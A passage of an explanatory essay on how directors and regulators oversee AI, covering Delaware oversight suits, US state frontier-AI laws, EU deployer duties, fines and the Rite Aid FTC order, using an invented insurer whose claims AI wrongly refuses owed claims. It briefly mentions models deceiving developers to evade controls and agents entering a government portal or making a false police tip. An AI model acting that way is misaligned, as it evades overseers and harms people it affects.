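The first board had no committee responsible for the claims system. Managers knew the system was refusing claims that the law required the insurer to pay, but they told directors only how quickly it paid people.

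A shareholders' lawsuit would have a good chance of surviving the first stage, because assessing claims is central to an insurer's business. The closest parallels are Blue Bell and the first Boeing case. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a more recent one. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let most of a lawsuit proceed against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent, who had allegedly failed to set up a system for overseeing compliance with drug regulations. A retailer's directors who did not know about its AI tool for scheduling meetings would face much less risk.

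**The second board read its reports but responded poorly.** It learned that 8.7% of refusals were wrong and gave managers a deadline to assess the worst-affected claims by hand. The managers missed it, and the board gave them two more months. By then the share of wrong refusals had fallen only to 7%.

These directors chose too weak a remedy, and many patients went unpaid as a result. The claim against them would still probably fail, as the one in the second Boeing case did, because they had tried to fix the problem. They had also set the 3% limit themselves, so exceeding it wouldn't in itself break the law.

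**The third board ignored reports that refusals were illegal.** The insurer's chief lawyer told the directors that 2,000 refusals a month were illegal because no doctor had reviewed them. Hiring doctors would cost $3 million a year, so the directors left the system running and agreed to discuss the cost in the next annual budget.

This is the strongest of the three claims. It resembles a 2025 case about Regions Bank, which had charged customers illegal overdraft fees. The bank paid a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to affected customers, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*. Its directors allegedly let the fees continue for a year and a half while the bank looked for ways to replace the revenue. The court found that this delay could amount to bad faith, even though the directors hadn't ignored the problem.

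Lawyers disagree about how far the second Boeing ruling changes the law. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden see a return to the older view that these claims rarely survive. They note that the court in the Regions case was willing to combine several weaker warnings, which could have helped Boeing's shareholders. However, the two results are compatible, because nobody showed that Boeing's board had chosen to keep breaking the law for profit.

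### No ruling on AI yet

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by 14 May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026), and none appears to have done so since. The nearest case may be from 2024, when a shareholder complained that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from centralising customers' data to train AI. The judge dismissed the case because the shareholder hadn't shown that asking the board to sue would be futile (Law360, *Delaware Vice Chancellor Shareholder Does Not Show Presuit Demand Was Futile*, 2024). This leaves open how closely directors have to watch an AI system.

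A pending lawsuit against directors and officers of UnitedHealth, which owns the largest US health insurer, is much closer to the fictional insurer's situation. *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* (Tozzi and Voreacos, 2026) reports that shareholders allege the board ignored serious risks for years and the company shut down an internal audit programme after it found problems in Medicare billing. The company declined to comment. The suit also covers the board's oversight of decisions about which care to pay for, according to the law firm Cohen Milstein, and Webull's *UnitedHealth’s Crisis Deepens* mentions "algorithmic care denials". But the suit covers so much else, including a huge data breach and share sales by insiders, that a judge could decide it without saying much about AI.

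Other shareholders have sued over how companies train AI. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a claim that Google's parent company unlawfully used creative works, images and voiceprints. Apple's directors face a similar claim about copyrighted material, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. In both cases, shareholders allege that the company broke the law. Such claims fit the existing test more easily than a complaint that an AI system performed poorly.

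Shareholders also need evidence of what directors knew. Delaware lets them demand some company records before they sue. In 2023, a shareholder of the insurer Cigna went to the Court of Chancery to get more information about an algorithm that allegedly let doctors sign off on claim denials in batches, according to *Cigna sued by shareholder following ProPublica report on mass claim denials* in Becker's Payer Issues.

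Courts probably don't need a new test for AI. The first Boeing case already involved software that acted automatically and directors who never learned what employees knew about its faults. Meson expects courts to ask whether directors made a good-faith effort to supervise a system, not whether they understood how a language model works. He goes too far in warning that deploying AI without proper governance could make directors liable before anyone switches the system on. Shareholders would still have to show bad faith, and the company must have suffered some harm.

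### Better oversight or better minutes

The best argument for the duty is that it gives directors a personal reason to ask for bad news. Boeing's board had no safety committee before the crashes, and the lawsuit helped create one that met regularly. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises other boards to assign responsibility for each critical risk and track whether managers fix problems. An insurer that did this would be more likely to discover its wrong refusals, and the cost would be small compared with the fine.

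Boeing's committee didn't prevent the door-plug accident. Managers reported in 2023 that the rate of incorrect certifications had been steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The directors' record of paying attention to the problem protected them from liability even though the problem hadn't improved. A single accident doesn't prove that the committee was useless, since nobody can count the accidents it may have prevented. Zurn didn't have to decide whether the committee had made aircraft safer.

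Debevoise also recommends detailed minutes, but a skilled lawyer could write them for a board that did very little. The insurer's directors could receive the same error rate every quarter for three years and approve a new plan each time. A judge might eventually conclude that they weren't really trying, but the second Boeing ruling suggests that this could take a long time.

Minutes can also hurt directors. In the third invented case, they would prove that the board knew the refusals were illegal and continued because of the cost. A board can't safely avoid this risk by recording less, because a lack of records helped shareholders in the Blue Bell and first Boeing cases.

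A stricter duty could make directors liable for poor results, but part-time directors might then refuse to join the boards of hospitals, airlines or AI companies, where even good oversight can't prevent every disaster. The present rule is better at getting directors to look for problems than to solve them. The insurer's shareholders could partly make up for this by voting against directors who let wrong refusals stay above 3% for a year, and they wouldn't need to prove bad faith to do so.

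### Who pays when directors lose

Directors seldom pay for oversight failures with their own money, because they have three kinds of protection.

An exculpation clause in a company's charter frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Almost all large Delaware companies have one, but it can't cover bad faith, which is why *Stone v. Ritter* matters so much in practice. The insurer's directors would owe nothing for carelessness but could owe millions for consciously ignoring illegal refusals. Since 2022, companies have also been able to protect some officers, but not against claims that shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

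An indemnity is a company's promise to cover a director's costs. The insurer could pay its directors' legal fees if they had acted in good faith. In a suit brought on the insurer's behalf, it generally couldn't also reimburse the damages, because the directors would owe that money to the insurer itself.

Delaware lets companies buy insurance for their directors, even against losses that the company itself isn't allowed to cover. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a court has made a final ruling that it happened, which gives directors a strong reason to settle first. Insurers, rather than the directors, paid the $237.5 million settlement at Boeing.

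In a 2006 article, Black, Cheffins and Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Trials are also very rare. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a case against Meta's directors and officers in July 2025 was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to reach trial. The defendants settled on the second day of the trial.

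This weakens the duty as a deterrent, though being accused of bad faith and questioned under oath is unpleasant enough to make some directors more careful. Directors may also find it harder to get insurance against claims about AI. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a clause that would exclude such claims from directors' policies. If these clauses became common, directors would have more reason to ask difficult questions about AI, but some might keep their companies from using it.

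### Australia's lower bar

Australian directors can be liable for carelessness alone. The Corporations Act requires them to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position, and the financial regulator, ASIC, can take them to court without waiting for shareholders to sue. Directors still have some protection for business decisions they make in good faith and on proper information.

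The leading case concerned Centro, a shopping-centre group whose 2007 accounts listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on managers and outside auditors, and pointed to the huge volume of their board papers. In 2011 the Federal Court found that they had breached their duty, because anyone with basic accounting knowledge who read the accounts carefully should have noticed the error. The judge, John Middleton, said a board can control how much information it receives.

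In Delaware, the same mistake would probably have counted only as carelessness. The second invented board would therefore be at greater risk of liability in Australia, where a court could ask whether a reasonable director would have given managers another two months. Directors who read the insurer's activity report without wondering why it had no error rate would also be at greater risk there.

The consequences for Centro's board were mild, however. The chief executive paid a A$30,000 penalty, and the non-executive directors received only a public declaration that they had broken the law. The maximum penalty has since risen to more than A$1 million. Australian companies can't excuse directors from this duty in advance or reimburse them for court-imposed penalties.

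Australia therefore makes it easier to hold a director responsible, while Delaware's rare successful claims can lead to much larger payments, mostly from insurers. Australia's approach seems better suited to a board that means well but doesn't ask enough questions, which is probably a more common problem than bad faith. But it relies heavily on ASIC, which can take only a few boards to court and may not hear about the insurer's wrong refusals until patients complain.

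## What regulators can require and punish

A regulator can prove that a company missed a filing deadline more easily than it can prove that oversight was ineffective. For a missed deadline, it only has to check whether the company filed the form on time. To show that the fictional insurer failed to oversee its claims system effectively, the regulator would have to decide what effective oversight required, and then show that Helen Marsh and her four case reviewers fell short of it. Most of the duties that US states have recently imposed on AI developers are closer to filing requirements.

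### Six duties, from easy to hard to prove

| Duty | What a regulator has to prove | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| File or publish a document | The document is missing or incomplete. | California, New York, Illinois |
| Report an incident by a deadline | The incident was serious enough to count, and the company knew about it by a certain date. | California, New York, Illinois, EU |
| Appoint someone | Nobody has the role, or the person lacks the powers that the law requires. | EU |
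| Commission an audit | No audit took place, or the auditor wasn't independent. | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Keep a published promise | The company said it would do something and didn't. | California, New York, Illinois |
| Oversee effectively | The overseers had too little time, skill or authority to catch the system's mistakes. | EU, from December 2027 |

The order is rough, because some duties are easy to prove in one form and hard in another. New York and Illinois require developers to name three contacts, which is easy to check, but the contacts only have to receive the state's questions. Proving that an appointed overseer had no real authority is harder, because it takes much the same evidence as proving that the oversight didn't work.

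### Three state laws on large developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The insurer only uses AI, so none of these laws applies to it.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it, and to comply with that framework. If the developer doesn't comply, the state's attorney general can seek a fine.

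This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but the company still decides what to promise. An investigator can check whether a company kept a promise to pause training when a model reached a certain score, but a company that writes only that it "may consider" a pause has promised almost nothing. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could drop a test and release a model before explaining the change, though it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model.

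New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is very similar to California's law. It requires developers to give slightly more detail about how they handle each risk. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and ask for further reports, so the state could respond to vague frameworks without passing another law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March to align the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

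| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
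| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of these developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, but the final law left them out.

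Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents. The auditor must also report on whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to carry out the framework, which is close to checking whether it has someone like Marsh who can act.

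This should help the attorney general considerably, because someone with inside access will have listed the developer's broken promises. But the act gives the state only a redacted copy of the report. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, which may include the evidence for the auditor's most serious findings. The act also doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling advice to the developer, the arrangement that compromised Enron's auditor.

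### What counts as an incident

A short deadline is useful only if the law covers the incident. The three states define a "critical safety incident" almost identically. The definition covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which generally means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The deception doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

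The incident with OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have met this definition, because the agent reached only aggregated statistics and hurt nobody. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police wouldn't have met it either. A developer could therefore have several such incidents in a year and not have to report any under these laws. When an incident is reportable, the developer must report it to a state office rather than to the organisation whose computers the agent entered. However, a developer that discovers an imminent danger to life must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

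In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by prolonging its investigation. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about the date.

The public will learn little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual totals from January 2027, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help a state without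 its own law learn about a danger, but wouldn't make more incidents reportable.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Regulators can see when a company hasn't filed a required form, but they usually need someone inside the company to tell them when it has broken a promise. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on what it has done in response.

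Directors and officers must see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that are about them. This could matter in a lawsuit over the directors' duty of oversight, since a director who had received a warning three times would struggle to argue that it never reached the board.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another team who sees a colleague delete test results would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators also dropped contractors from the bill at a late stage, according to a California Legislature analysis, although developers may use contractors for some testing.

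In California, an employee who sues has to show that speaking up contributed to, for example, her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees because the company holds most of the records about why it dismissed someone. The Illinois act does not include this rule.

### The EU's duties on deployers

The EU AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people with enough authority and support. This requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used on their own, for example in hiring or credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August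 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

These rules generally don't apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. The insurer's vendor replaces its model every six weeks, so someone would have to decide which updates were significant, and both the vendor and the insurer would have a reason to say none were.

The claims system might not count as high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that assess risks and set prices for health insurance, and a lawyer could argue that refusing a claim is neither. The postponement gives companies more time to prepare, but the Act can't protect the insurer's patients until someone settles whether the list covers refusing claims.

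Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities will still oversee most deployers.

### Why effective oversight is hard to prove

Suppose the claims system is high-risk and an EU regulator thinks four reviewers can't oversee it properly. The insurer produces training certificates, a written procedure and a log showing that a person confirmed every refusal. The regulator then has to show that the reviewers still lacked the "necessary" competence, authority or support.

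The regulator could ask a specialist to reassess a sample of claims, though the result would be imprecise. Suppose it finds that 8.7% of confirmed refusals were wrong. The insurer could reply that its staff also made mistakes before it bought the system, and that nobody measured how many. The Act sets no acceptable error rate, so the regulator would have to persuade a court that 8.7% was too high and that the reviewers' working conditions were to blame.

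Much of the evidence about whether a review was adequate also isn't written down. A log can record that a reviewer spent 50 seconds on a claim, but that doesn't establish whether she reviewed it properly, since she may have spotted an obvious problem in 20. The best witnesses are the reviewers, who still work for the company under investigation and may be reluctant to speak against it.

Legislators could replace the vague duty with something measurable, such as a minimum of 20 minutes per refusal. The regulator could then prove a breach from the log. But reviewers could comply by leaving claims open on their screens while they did other work, and a fixed number would suit few other systems. A better rule might require deployers to test their reviewers with planted errors and report how many they caught. This would measure what the law is meant to ensure, though a company could still choose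 easy cases unless the regulator supplied the test.

### How large a fine has to be

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The EU AI Act lets authorities fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of its rules, including those for deployers.

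| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | $15 million |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | $150 million |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | $1.5 billion |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. For a company at the threshold, the EU ceiling would be €15 million, because the Act caps fines for all but smaller firms at €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher. For banned uses of AI, the percentage rises to 7%.

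The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a penalty's deterrent effect depends on its size and on the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $4 million by skipping a test that its framework requires. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the developer even if the fine were certain. A $15 million fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it were more than about 27%.

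New York could seek more than one fine, and a first violation and five later ones could cost a developer $16 million. But the act doesn't specify how to count violations, and a developer would argue that one skipped test was one violation. Audits raise a similar problem in Illinois, where a developer could save money by skipping the first audit if a thorough one cost $2 million, though skipping a second could cost it $3 million.

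Legislators had considered higher fines. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and California also cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. At the revenue threshold, a $10 million fine would have been 2% of revenue, close to the EU's level. For the $50 billion company, it would have been 0.02%.

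Fines based on turnover can be large in practice. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, and in 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, roughly 1% of its revenue the year before. However, regulators don't have to impose the maximum, and big fines can lead to years of appeals.

This arithmetic leaves out other consequences. A developer that the attorney general sued for breaking its safety promises could lose customers, and its shareholders could argue that the directors had knowingly let it break the law. Some executives would worry more about that than about the company paying $1 million. A fine on an individual manager can also hurt more than its size suggests. TSB's former chief information officer, for example, paid about a tenth of his annual income.

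### Staff to investigate and power to stop

The chance of catching violations depends partly on how many people are enforcing the rules. New York's AI office announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, created a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers have to pay the AI office's costs, so it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget. The office will also publish a list of registered developers, which makes a missing one easy to notice; New York City's law on hiring tools has no such list.

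A developer that operates in New York without registering faces a fine of $1,000 a day. Neither New York's act nor SB 53 gives officials a specific power to halt a dangerous release. Officials can seek a penalty afterwards, but that is of little use if the harm is irreversible.

Three federal proposals would change this and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article by the news site Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so officials would no longer have to wait for a breach. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety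 standards. None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

### The order against Rite Aid

Regulators can also impose governance duties on a single company after it has caused harm. Between 2012 and 2020 the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. They searched an 11-year-old girl. The errors were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

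The FTC sued Rite Aid in December 2023 and announced a settlement the same day. According to Dori's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, it was the agency's first action over alleged discrimination by automated decision-making. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed that February, banned the company from using facial recognition in its shops and online for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the customers' images and any algorithms built from them, and confirm this under penalty of perjury.

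Before it could use any other biometric surveillance, such as voice recognition, Rite Aid had to set up a programme with many of the structures that the insurer needs:

- A qualified employee had to be responsible for it.
- Staff had to test each system under realistic conditions before using it and every year afterwards.
- Operators needed yearly training that covered automation bias.
- The board had to receive a written assessment of the risks to customers at least once a year.
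- The company had to stop using a system if it lacked good scientific evidence of accuracy, or couldn't promptly remove a risk of serious harm.

The last requirement is unusually strong because it specifies when the company must stop, instead of only requiring it to consider the risks. But all these duties applied only if Rite Aid chose to use such a system again.

Its duties on information security applied whether it did or not. For 20 years, an outside assessor would examine Rite Aid's security programme every two years. An FTC official had to approve the assessor, who couldn't rely mainly on managers' assurances. Every year the chief executive had to certify to the FTC that the company was following the order. This gives the FTC a signed statement about a duty that is hard to check, and a chief executive who might ignore a report from the IT department will probably ask more questions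 before signing the certification.

An FTC order had already imposed security duties on Rite Aid in 2010, and Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes that the FTC accused the company of breaking it. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had assessed many of its suppliers' security orally and kept no supporting documents. The order's detailed requirements had therefore not been enough to make the company comply, though they gave the FTC something specific to enforce.

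Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled, and it paid no fine. It left bankruptcy in 2024, filed again in May 2025 and closed its last shops that October, less than two years into the new order's five-year ban. The case shows what a regulator can demand, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a company under such an order would oversee AI better.

### Structures as proof of compliance

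In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that the vagueness of the 1960s US ban on discrimination at work let employers shape its meaning. Employers didn't know exactly what the law required, so they wrote policies, opened complaints offices and ran training courses. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these practices until they were standard among respectable employers. Judges then began to treat them as signs of fairness, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination.

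A 2011 article by Edelman and colleagues examined more than a thousand federal court rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures in this way. Judges were most likely to defer when a case depended on something they couldn't easily observe. Effective oversight of AI is hard to observe, for the same reasons it would be hard for the EU regulator to observe at the insurer. Judges may find it easier to ask whether the insurer has a committee and a training programme than whether its reviewers can recognise a wrong refusal.

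SB 53 arguably speeds up the process Edelman described, in which employers influenced what courts accepted as compliance. That took employers decades, whereas California asks developers to write their own frameworks and then judges them by those frameworks. If most developers adopt similar wording, a court could come to see it as the normal standard of care.

One defence of oversight structures is that they create the records enforcement depends on. The UK regulator could fine TSB's chief information officer because a document listed what he was responsible for. The FTC could accuse Rite Aid of breaking the 2010 order partly because the company couldn't produce records the order required. If a company has no named owner, no log and no committee, an investigator may never find out who knew about a problem. Courts also sometimes look beyond whether a committee exists. In the second Boeing case,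 the judge examined what the safety committee had read and done.

In a 2006 article, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared 708 US workplaces over about three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular people responsible for progress, through a committee or a dedicated post, led to the broadest gains. These employers weren't chosen at random, and managing a workforce differs from supervising software, but the result is a reason to favour named responsibility over another training course.

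Edelman's warning is most useful as advice on which records to demand. A regulator that asks only for the insurer's policy and a list of its committee's members will mostly get proof that the policy and committee exist. It should also ask how many refusals a random recheck found to be wrong, and when Marsh last suspended the system. Similarly, when Illinois's auditors assess whether a developer has "empowered" its senior staff, they could ask for a record of every time a senior employee tried to delay a release and what happened next.
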